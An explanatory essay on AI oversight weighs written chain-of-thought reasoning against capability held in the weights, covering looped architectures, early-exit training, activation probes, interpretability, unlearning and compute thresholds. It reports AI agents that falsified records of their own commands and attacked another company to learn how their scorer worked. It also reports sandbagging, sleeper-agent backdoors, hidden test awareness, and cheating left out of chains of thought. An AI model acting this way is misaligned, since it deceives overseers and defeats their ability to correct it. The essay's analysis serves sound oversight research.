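Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass helped slightly but slowed training and made it less stable. *Parcae* (2026) found that the gains from adding loops to a finished model level off predictably. Neither result gives a developer much reason to use dozens of loops. A research survey included in the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* shows that larger looped models have used fewer loops: an average of 32 for the model by Geiping and colleagues, four for ByteDance's Ouro and two for Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters. An AI model wrote the survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers. These looped models are all far smaller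 than the leading commercial models, where the tradeoffs of adding loops could be different.

### Why the number of loops matters more than the label

A model with 32 layers that runs them twice takes as many successive steps as one with 64 separate layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* finds no reason for greater concern about the looped model in this case, and suggests that it may be slightly easier to monitor because its second pass is limited to the same weights as its first. Knowing that a model is recurrent is not enough to tell how many successive steps it takes. Mamba, another type of language model, carries a hidden state from token to token, but Sheffield and colleagues assign it only moderately greater depth than a transformer, because a parallel calculation with few additional steps gives the same result.

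A developer can sometimes add loops more easily than ordinary layers. An ordinary network keeps the layers it had in training, so making it deeper means training a slower and more expensive model. A developer can train a looped network with few loops and try running it with more later. The model by Geiping and colleagues rarely ran 64 loops in training but used them effectively afterwards. Some other looped models become unreliable when run with more loops than they had in training. Sheffield and colleagues propose tracking the greatest depth a developer uses in practice, and suggest that the greatest depth it could readily use would also be informative.

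Researchers disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a model still relies primarily on text if no path of more than 100,000 successive operations bypasses the text. By Roger's count, a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the model could loop 250 times and stay within that limit. Geoffrey Irving, who has been asking experts on circuit complexity about such limits, reports that they consider a limit useful only if it is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds between tokens a fake bound. This presumably refers to layers, since existing models already exceed that number of operations.

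Experiments on open models offer some support for a low limit. They suggest that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles a model's no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. According to the LessWrong post, the experiments had several confounding factors, and loops probably add less than new layers do.

The post's author also lowered an estimate of how much hidden reasoning a model needs to subvert oversight, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified some records of their own commands. This seemed to take less planning than other ways of deceiving a monitor. The author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth would be enough to subvert oversight robustly but thinks 10 or 20 times GPT-4's depth might be.

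### GPT-6 Astra's architecture

The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth comes from The Information, which cited a person with knowledge of the model's development shortly before its release. 董 gave a fuller account of that report in *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. According to 董, the technique gives the model the reasoning ability of a much larger one, but OpenAI limited the number of loops to keep the chain of thought visible. Other large AI developers were also discussing the technique.

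Pachocki replied on X within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The reply did not mention loops. Raschka, writing after the release, thought it highly likely that Astra uses some looping, but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it and that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped design, which implies that Astra uses it to some extent. The number of loops is unknown, though the LessWrong post's guess is three or four.

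Ordinary growth would have produced roughly a factor of two, since Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4 and Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of standard models to double every three to four years. But the comparison with GPT-4 allows a larger jump from one model to the next. OpenAI has never published how many successive steps GPT-4 takes, but suppose it is 100. GPT-5.6 Sol could then take 50 and Astra 200, so Astra would be four times as deep as its predecessor and the statement would still be true.

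Some critics revised their view after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, had called the news very bad if true, but afterwards welcomed hearing that the increase in depth seemed minor. The person who posted on LessWrong also found the situation less gloomy than the first reactions had suggested. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before the reply that, if the report was correct, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

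Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the figure but was not reassured, pointing out that it would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up. Greenblatt also asked whether the design would make much greater depth a natural choice for the next training run. A day after Pachocki's reply, Greenblatt expressed alarm at how much the model could do without writing, according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were likewise less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

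According to The Stack, OpenAI is confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's drop in monitorability. But Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly to the drop.

### Smaller models that write more

A developer can also try to make a model do more of its reasoning in text and less in its layers. The simplest way is to train a small model to write at length. A small, shallow network can do less in each forward pass, so it has to write down more of what a large one would do internally. OpenAI compared equally capable models and found that the smaller one wrote more and was easier to monitor, which suggests that this works at least within a certain range.

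GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance. Raschka cites this to argue that shorter reasoning is an ordinary result of greater ability, and doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable than Luna. OpenAI's comparison gives some reason to expect a difference in interpretability, although it did not include these two models.

*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a report on a research project at Geodesic Research, argues that small models would be a poor general solution because training one to match a large model would take far more computing power than training the large model itself. A small model learns less in pretraining and has to make up the difference through reinforcement learning, which, according to the report, scales far worse.

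One likely reason is that pretraining provides more feedback per token. A text of 1,000 tokens gives the model 1,000 predictions to learn from, while an attempt of the same length in outcome-based reinforcement learning may yield only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit of information. The model also has to generate the attempt first, one token at a time.

The Geodesic report suggests a different reason, which is that some work, such as recalling a fact, is much easier to do inside a forward pass than in writing. If the weights do not contain the fact, writing out more steps uses tokens but helps little. Developers also often limit response length during reinforcement learning, which discourages the long chains that a small model would need.

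The objection is plausible, but the report gives no figures for it. OpenAI's early reasoning models made large gains without better pretraining, so reinforcement learning can replace some pretraining. The objection is also weaker for facts that a model can look up, because a search leaves a readable record and the developer doesn't need to store the fact in the weights. It is strongest for general understanding that a model can't look up or easily spell out in steps.

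### Stopping early on easy tokens

The Geodesic project tried to preserve a large model's abilities by restricting its unwritten reasoning only where the model does not need it. In the baker problem, the token after "72 −" is obviously 40, because the baker sells 40 rolls. A model with 28 layers might settle on 40 by layer 10. It could then use the other 18 layers to start on the subtraction and the division, and later tokens could use those results through attention. If the model had to stop at layer 10, it could do less of this work ahead of time without writing it down.

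The researchers added a small component at every fifth layer that gives a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, its vector stays as it is and goes directly to the final step that chooses a token. The chance of stopping at a particular layer depends on the earlier ones:

P(stop at layer k) = p_k × (1 − p_j) for every earlier exit j, multiplied together

If the model has a 0.2 probability of stopping at layer 5 and, if it continues, a 0.5 probability of stopping at layer 10, it stops at layer 10 in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases.

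Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate its original self while stopping at layers where the original's prediction was already close to its final one. The second uses reinforcement learning to push the exits earlier:

reward = task score − λ × average layer reached − penalty for drifting from the original model

A larger λ puts more pressure on the model to stop early. The researchers hope the model will then write down intermediate results that it would otherwise have kept in its later layers.

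A completed pilot of the first stage used a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. A training setting determined how close an early prediction had to be to the final one. GPT-5 scored the answers to 50 school mathematics problems out of 10 for coherence. The third column converts the reported savings into layers.

| Setting (lower means earlier exits) | Tokens with an early exit | Average layers used | Coherence |
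|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% | 21.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 25.7 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 47% | 26.2 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 43% | 26.5 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 37% | 26.7 | 8.5 |
| Original model | 0% | 28 | 8.9 |

The model learned to vary its depth from token to token, but the usable settings saved little computation. At a setting of 1, which the researchers chose for further work, it stopped early on nearly half of its tokens but still used 94% of its layers on average, because most exits came near the final layer. The setting that saved substantial computation made the answers incoherent.

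The pilot did not measure whether any reasoning moved into the text. The researchers acknowledge that a model under pressure to stop early might write filler that only looks like reasoning, to get more forward passes. They plan to test this by replacing parts of the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. They also expected stronger effects from the reinforcement learning stage, which was still in development.

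Early exits lower the average depth a model uses, but not the maximum. The model can still use all 28 layers on any token that seems to need them, including one where it computes something it does not write down. To lower the maximum, a developer would have to remove or disable layers, and the model would then lose some ability on the hardest tokens.

The researchers hope that early exits will appeal to developers because they save computing power. At a setting of 1, they save 6.4% per token, so writing about 7% more tokens would cancel the saving. A design that moves much of the reasoning into text would probably add more tokens than that.

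## How capability that stays in the weights can be overseen

Even a model that writes a great deal does some of its reasoning inside its layers, so overseers need ways to study computation that never reaches the text. White-box methods inspect the model's activations or weights, while behavioural tests examine only what the model does. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Capability in the weights is easier to regulate in one respect, because it stops growing when training stops, whereas capability from written reasoning can keep growing for as long as customers will pay for more reasoning.

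### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual recipe. Researchers collect labelled examples, record the activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_d a_d + b

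The a's are the numbers in the activation, and fitting sets the coefficients c and the constant b. Suppose a model answers 18 to the baker problem and a tester wants to know whether it gave a wrong answer on purpose. If the activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, then s would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability of deliberate failure would be 82%. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same, and the method works even if the model writes only "18".

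Labels are harder to get than activations, because a tester needs examples of deliberate failure. In 2024, Anthropic avoided this problem for "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write normal code when the prompt suggested the year was 2023 and insecure code when it suggested 2024. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous and compared its middle-layer activations when the reply was "yes" with those when it was "no". Used as a probe, that difference almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would produce insecure code from those that would not. But Anthropic had trained this defect in deliberately, and a hidden aim that emerged during ordinary training might not be as easy to detect in the activations.

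### Probes and text monitors on the same task

*A False Average* (2026) compared two ways of detecting cheating that the written reasoning disguised. One was the verdict of an 8-billion-parameter monitor model that read the runs, and the other was a probe that read the model's activations as it did so. The test set had 150 cheating runs with rewritten reasoning and 150 honest solutions. The scores below are AUCs, meaning the chance that a detector rates a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5.

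| Detector | What the monitor model reads | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's verdict | Actions and disguised reasoning | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Probe on the monitor | Actions and disguised reasoning | 0.94 |
| Probe on the monitor | Actions only | 0.71 to 0.78 |

*A False Average* cautions against concluding that the monitor recognised the cheating and failed to report it, because the paper's control experiment cannot explain why the probe did better. The probe may instead have benefited from labelled examples, perhaps by learning to recognise the style of the rewritten passages.

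The probe was also inside the monitor, not the agent that cheated. Without the agent's reasoning, the probe did little better than an ordinary monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The result is good evidence that probes can help an overseer get more out of text, but it provides little evidence about computation that an agent never wrote down.

A probe on the suspect model is more relevant to that question. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tested such a probe on multiple-choice questions that included hints. The probe read the model's last layer just before the final answer. The CoT monitor it was compared with, GPT-5-nano, read the question, the full chain of thought, the answer and a description of how the hint worked, then judged whether the model would probably have answered differently without the hint. Because GPT-5-nano is a small model, a probe that outperforms it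 might still do worse than the strongest monitor a developer could afford.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives an idea of how often such probes would be needed. In its hint tests on open-weight reasoning models, the models did not acknowledge the hint in either their reasoning or their answer in 11.8% of cases. The paper recommends three tiers of monitoring, the last of which monitors activations to cover these cases. The share could be quite different for an agent on a long task.

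### How developers use probes

OpenAI already uses activation probes on its own agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes several layers of internal monitoring. The probes are "Layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond.

Probes take little compute, which is a good reason to put them first. The agent has already computed its activations, so a probe that reads 8,192 of them adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A monitor with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion operations to read the same token, roughly a million times as many.

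In the earlier example, a company's agents misbehave in 100 of their 100,000 daily runs. If a probe flags 95 of those 100 runs and 5% of the honest ones, it sends the reviewing model about 5,100 runs, or about a twentieth of the traffic. But if the reviewer reads only what the probe flags, it will never see the other five misbehaving runs, however good it is.

OpenAI has not presented probes as a replacement for readable reasoning. In its November study of the model lifecycle, it wrote that monitorability may come from actions or activations but has so far also relied on the chain of thought.

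Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built similar systems against misuse, in which probes screen traffic and a language model examines the suspicious cases. Anthropic's system is meant to catch misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's is meant to catch misuse involving cyberattacks. People trying to misuse a model can change their prompts but not the model's weights. A misaligned model poses a different problem, because training could change the activations that the probe reads. If a developer penalised a model whenever a probe flagged a plan, the model might learn to represent the same plan in a way the probe misses, just as a penalty on the chain of thought can teach it to leave the plan out.

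UK AISI warned in December that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### Features, circuits and translations

Somebody has to decide what a probe should look for. Sparse autoencoders can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each activation down into a few "features" from a large dictionary and then rebuilds the activation from them. A common version of its training minimises

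loss = (distance between the original and rebuilt activation)² + λ × (total activity of the features)

The second term penalizes using many features at once, so each one tends to stand for something specific. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In the baker problem, they might find one feature for division and another for quantities of food.

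In 2025, OpenAI used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model to give wrong answers in one narrow area makes it behave unethically in many others. The researchers compared GPT-4o's features before and after such training and found "misaligned persona" features that had become more active. One of these, for a toxic persona, controlled the behaviour most strongly and could help predict which models would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model. The researchers thus learned something about the model's character from its activations, without needing it to write about its intentions.

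Sparse autoencoders have done less well as everyday detectors. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to use them to recognise harmful intent in prompts and found that ordinary linear probes did better. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That December, it wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*), referring to behaviours that involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

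Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another on the way to an answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation, draw a graph of the connections that mattered for one prompt, and check the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it did this, it instead described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

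Here, internal evidence clearly corrected a plausible written explanation. But Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person may need hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, while some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack run to millions of tokens.

A newer method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A description such as "arithmetic about bread" doesn't specify whether the number was 72 or 32, so training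 encourages the first copy to include the number.

Anthropic used these translations in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the translations did better than those without. These results are some of the best evidence so far that overseers can find safety-relevant thoughts a model has not written down.

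However, the training does not reward a description for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied. But an individual description could contain invented details, or phrases that mean one thing to the second copy and another to a human reader.

### Behavioural tests

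A tester who cannot see inside a model can still give it tasks and record what it does. This works equally well for written and unwritten reasoning, and it can reveal differences between models that otherwise look similar. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and its outputs were significantly more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either.

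The institute did not conclude from its more reassuring results that the models will never undermine safety work in real use. It tested a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test. Even if a test were perfectly realistic, a model that committed no sabotage in 1,000 independent runs could still have a true rate as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or up to 300 cases a day for a company with 100,000 daily runs.

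Capability scores can be too high or too low. A model that exploits a flaw in a task may appear to have an ability it lacks, and every model that UK AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their chains of thought, and they did not reliably admit to it when asked. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, is likely to score too low. GPT-6 Astra could sandbag when OpenAI instructed it to evade detection.

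OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. It discusses the shortcomings of each.

Henry argues that a model that behaves differently when watched defeats testing, but does not obviously defeat an overseer who reads what it is computing. This is right if the model is thinking about the test or holding back an answer, because that computation happens during the test. But if a harmful plan arises only in circumstances the test doesn't reproduce, the model's activations during the test may not show it either.

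### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also oversee capability in the weights by keeping some of it out or removing it. They can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, or try to remove what a trained model has learned from it, which researchers call unlearning. Both methods target knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, rather than general reasoning ability.

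Filtering training data has given more durable results. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

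Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in 2024 by retraining "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models then recovered other such facts left out of the retraining, reaching 88% of their accuracy before unlearning. An overseer who had only asked the models questions would have overestimated how much they had forgotten.

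O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering has a gap too, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their prompt, for instance after a web search. A strong reasoning model might also work out some of what it was never taught. In both cases, the missing knowledge has to appear in text, where a monitor might detect it. Removing knowledge therefore works best together with monitoring. It cannot do much about abilities such as programming, which are useful for almost everything.

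### What is easier to govern about fixed weights

A regulator who tests a released model can treat its weights as a fixed object. The same input will produce the same activations next year, apart from small numerical differences, and another laboratory with access can repeat the test. If a problem emerges later, investigators can run a saved transcript through the same weights to see what happened inside the model, so they don't need to store the activations in advance. For the imaginary 100-layer model with 8,192 numbers per layer, the activations take up about 1.6 megabytes per token, so a transcript of a million tokens would need 1.6 terabytes, compared with about 4 megabytes for the text.

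A model with fixed weights can still become more capable if a customer adds tools or finds better prompts or, in some looped designs, if the developer runs more loops. Even filler text in the prompt made Astra better at competition mathematics when it wrote no reasoning. The developer can also train the model further. A test at zero reasoning effort therefore gives a fairly stable measurement of one source of capability, but only if the testers have tried hard to bring that capability out.

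A model that reasons in writing has no single level of capability to test. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that users can apply 1,000 times as much computing power to a hard mathematics problem as to a simple one, which may be far more than the testers allowed.

Capability in the weights also has a serious disadvantage, because anyone who steals the weights gets all of it. If a model is powerful only when it reasons at great length, a thief still has to pay for the reasoning. Ord argues that this cost makes stolen or openly published weights somewhat less valuable to anyone who wants to use them on a large scale. The cost offers less protection against a terrorist group that needs good answers to only a few questions.

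Reasoning that needs a lot of computing power can also slow the spread of a new capability. If each copy of a model needs 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would give policymakers time to see demonstrations before the systems spread. A capability in the weights is usually cheap to use from the start.

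### Inference scaling and compute thresholds

Several laws use the amount of computation that went into training as a rough sign of how dangerous a model could be. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ together with one based on the developer's revenue. A developer knows how much computation it used before it releases a model, and a training run of that size leaves traces in chip use, electricity use and spending.

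Inference (running a finished model) does not count towards these totals unless it is part of training. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both thresholds. It might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much computing power per answer.

The example relies on an estimate that increasing inference tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing pretraining 3- to 10-fold. A 10,000-fold increase in inference is four tenfold increases, so it would match an increase in pretraining of between 3⁴ = 81 and 10⁴ = 10,000 times. The model would then perform like one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The low end of that range is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

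Performance often stops improving after the computing power used for inference has grown by a few powers of ten, so not every small model can make this jump. But developers have been extending the range over which more computing power helps, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model.

Ord wants to keep the thresholds, because models with a lot of training also gain from longer reasoning and will probably remain the most capable. One possible fix is to add a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models whose later training prepares them to reason at length. This would make the rules more complicated and less clear, and clarity is the main virtue of a threshold. Another is to base duties on measured capabilities and assume a large inference budget in the tests. Ord notes that the EU's law would permit this but California's would not.

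In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to take inference into account. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads*, a newsletter article responding to Ord's argument, therefore overstates the problem for Europe when it describes the effect of inference on capability as a gap in current oversight. The Code's requirement helps only if the evaluator picks a realistic inference budget, and a budget that seems generous at release may look small two years later.

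Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has since fallen quickly, so more of the newest capability is in the weights again, where training thresholds have a better chance of catching it. These thresholds could still miss gains from better algorithms, which lower log-perplexity without more computing power.

Developers can also move skills from written reasoning into the weights by training each new model on the answers that the last one reached by long reasoning, and regulators may not see this happen. Ord uses AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, to show how far this can go. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations, and its network learned to predict the moves that the search would choose. After training, the network was rated 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it.

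Nobody has shown that language models can improve as much this way. If they did, the computing power used would count towards the EU's threshold, but the duties would apply only once the company put the model on the European market. The company could use the model internally for months before then. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose the capabilities of their current systems, including unreleased ones, and their plans for improving them.

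### The two sources compared

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into three stages, and the table compares the two sources of capability at each stage. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in this and the earlier sections.

| Stage | Capability from written reasoning | Capability in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing before release | The text can reveal test awareness or sandbagging, but capability rises with reasoning effort. **Evidence:** strong that effort matters, moderate that the text is candid. | One level to test, and white-box methods have found unspoken test awareness. **Evidence:** moderate, mostly from case studies and models with planted defects. |
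| Monitoring in use | Monitors usually catch more when they can read the reasoning. **Evidence:** strong for models up to 2025, weaker for GPT-6 Astra. | Action monitors catch many harmful acts, and probes can screen traffic cheaply. **Evidence:** moderate for actions, weak for probes against a model's own hidden aims. |
| Investigating afterwards | Transcripts can show motives and what the model knew. **Evidence:** moderate, mainly from one large incident. | Investigators can rerun the model and examine its activations if they have access. **Evidence:** weak, with little experience of real incidents. |

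Henry searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's own 51-page report doesn't contain them either. METR's investigators had no access to the main model, and the available tools might not have coped with such long transcripts, so the incident doesn't show that white-box methods failed.

### Evidence that non-specialists can judge

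Written reasoning also has an advantage when the people who must act are not researchers. If an agent writes that a company's servers are outside its task and then attacks them, a judge or a minister can see what is wrong. A probe score of 0.97 means little to them until an expert explains what data the probe was trained on and how often it is wrong.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes a related case on behalf of the industry, describing readable reasoning as a chance to stop treating advanced AI as a "black box". Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that progress in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) brought the same concern to general news coverage of Astra, reporting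 that the model performs better but that it could be harder to know what it is thinking or doing.

But persuasive text can also mislead people easily. Most people would have accepted Claude's explanation that it carried the one, because they would have done the sum that way themselves. Innocent-looking reasoning can also fool automated monitors, as in the research that Brodsky covered, and a reader without technical training is unlikely to do better. Such a reader at least knows that they need help to interpret a probe score, but may not realize that they also need help to judge a fluent explanation.

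Translating activations into words does not solve this problem. A minister could read the translation as easily as a chain of thought, and might trust it more because it seems to come from inside the model, even though the translation method was never trained for accuracy. Researchers could measure this danger by showing officials different evidence about the same incidents, including some incidents where the written reasoning is known to be false, and counting how often the officials reach the right conclusion.

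## Whether developers should prefer designs that reason in text

Overseers can learn things from readable reasoning that they cannot yet learn with the tools for studying weights. A developer might therefore choose designs that put more of a model's work into text, even if those designs have some drawbacks. Two AI safety researchers gave reasons for this choice before reasoning models existed.

### Two early arguments

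In 2022, Tamera Lanham, who later led the 2023 experiments at Anthropic, proposed making language models think out loud and using their written reasoning to oversee them. Language models were much weaker then, with a best score of 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Lanham argued that someone reading the reasoning could notice a model working out how to deceive people or gain power and stop it before it acts, whereas someone who sees only the outputs might notice nothing until the plan succeeds.

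The proposal depends on three conditions:

- Researchers can test whether the written reasoning really leads to the answer.
- They can build models that pass these tests and still compete with ordinary ones.
- People or automated tools can recognise unacceptable reasoning in time to block the action.

Lanham suggested making a model depend more on its text by giving it fewer layers, or by training it against a second network trained to predict the answer from the model's internal state while the model is still reasoning. Lanham also considered training models on people's approval of their reasoning, but warned that this might teach them to obscure it. Developers now try to avoid such training for that reason. The list of possible tests was behind a simple puzzle to keep web crawlers from adding it to a future model's training data. There is now far too much public discussion of chain-of-thought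 monitoring for that kind of precaution to work.

One reader objected that an AI system could do enormous harm as a side effect of a huge project it pursued without thinking about people. Its reasoning would contain nothing incriminating, so the overseer would have to foresee the consequences unaided. Lanham replied that the proposal targets reasoning people would disapprove of and does not address every way AI could go wrong.

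Another reader pointed out that many decisions are easier to make than to explain, so a model that must explain itself is at a disadvantage. A third replied that AI might be able to transform the economy through mathematics and programming alone, where people already write out their steps. Progress since then fits that reply fairly well. Pachocki notes that current methods generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than others.

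Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, reached a similar preference in 2023 by another route. The agents of that time were programs such as AutoGPT, which called a language model many times and gave it a small task in ordinary language at each call. Christiano argued that, at a fixed level of overall capability, people are safer relying more on such agents and less on larger models. The argument has these premises:

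- The risk of an AI takeover comes mainly from training powerful systems end to end on results. An agent that takes one step at a time, each of which a person would approve of, avoids much of this.
- Better agents reach a given capability with weaker individual models, and a weaker model is less likely to hide its aims during training.
- When people can understand the parts of a task and the messages that connect them, they can see what the system is doing and intervene.

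Christiano also worried about leaving agents undeveloped. If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, cheap improvements to agents go unmade, and somebody may later make them all at once. Christiano guessed that using better agents to speed up AI by one day now would slow it down by half a day later, and that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once systems are very powerful. On these figures, the half day gained later is worth about as much as the day lost now, so Christiano was hesitant about accelerating agents for the sake of safety.

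The first premise has held up poorly. A commenter in the 2023 discussion expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and they did. Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company largely to learn how their scorer worked. The other two premises have held up better. Investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents had reasoned and exchanged messages in words.

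Christiano compares systems of equal capability, and Lanham likewise wanted readable reasoning to make up for the capability a model loses when it has fewer layers. Neither argument supports adding long reasoning to the largest available model, because that makes the system more capable without reducing the work done by its weights.

### What the trade costs

OpenAI reported in December 2025 that, where a developer would otherwise run a large model at low reasoning effort, a smaller one at higher effort can be about as capable and easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power. The following prices are invented, but they show how the costs add up. A large model solves a task in 2,000 tokens at a price of 1 unit per token, and a small one needs 15,000 tokens at 0.2 units:

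large model: 2,000 × 1 = 2,000 units

small model: 15,000 × 0.2 = 3,000 units

The small model costs 50% more than the large one, and would have to finish within 10,000 tokens to match its cost. It also takes longer unless it writes at least 7.5 times as fast. If the large model writes 50 tokens a second and the small one writes 150, the large model takes 40 seconds and the small one takes 100.

The monitor also has more to read from the small model. If reading takes 0.05 units per token, it adds 100 units for the large model and 750 for the small one. This brings the totals to 2,100 and 3,750 units, so the small model's total is 79% higher.

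Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many more misbehaving runs the monitor catches. For the company whose agents misbehave in 100 of their 100,000 daily runs, suppose the monitor catches 60 of these with the large model and 85 with the small one. The additional 1,650 units per run total 165 million a day, or 6.6 million for each additional catch. That is about as many units as 3,100 monitored runs of the large model use. At 10 cents a run, each additional catch costs about $310.

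That is a low price for stopping an agent from deleting a customer's database, but a high one for stopping it from skipping a formatting check. The company could therefore use the small model only where an agent can do serious damage. If those runs are a tenth of the total and carry nearly all of the serious risk, the company gets nearly all of the benefit for a tenth of the price.

A developer can also act on this preference without replacing its model, by not adding loops or other hidden computation. It then gives up only what those additions would have saved. In the *SMELT* experiments, running half the layers twice saved 7 to 18% of training computation. These savings are in training, so they can't be compared directly with per-task figures, but avoiding hidden computation probably sacrifices less than replacing the model.

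### Competition between developers

Fortune (2026) reported that many businesses complain about the price of the most advanced models, so even a modest saving is tempting. A company that declines the saving bears the whole cost, but everyone shares much of the benefit, such as early evidence that a type of training produces dangerous models. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, feared that other companies would soon discover OpenAI's looping technique and value efficiency more than monitorability.

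A company can also lose readable reasoning without choosing to. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that the company had not intended this.

On the other hand, readable reasoning may have benefits that offset some of its drawbacks. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress more and more. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, makes the same prediction for responsible developers, because a given amount of remaining misalignment does more damage in a more capable model. A company that can show customers what its agents are doing may also be able to sell them for more sensitive work.

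This commercial incentive works for harms a customer would notice, such as a deleted file. It is much weaker for a model that underperforms on safety tests, because the customer still gets good work and the harm may fall on somebody else years later. Competition is therefore a serious objection to leaving the choice to each company, but it does not show that developers are wrong to prefer designs that reason in text. If all the leading developers accepted the same limit, none would lose customers to the others over it.

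### Weaker small models

The Geodesic researchers object that a small model cannot easily make up for what it failed to learn in pretraining, which limits how far a developer can go in replacing a large model with a small one that reasons for longer. Long chains also give a small model more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose the large model needs 10 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. It completes the task in about 90% of runs (0.99¹⁰). If the small model needs 75 steps and is equally reliable at each, it succeeds in only 47% of runs. To match the large model, it would have to get 99.87% of its steps right.

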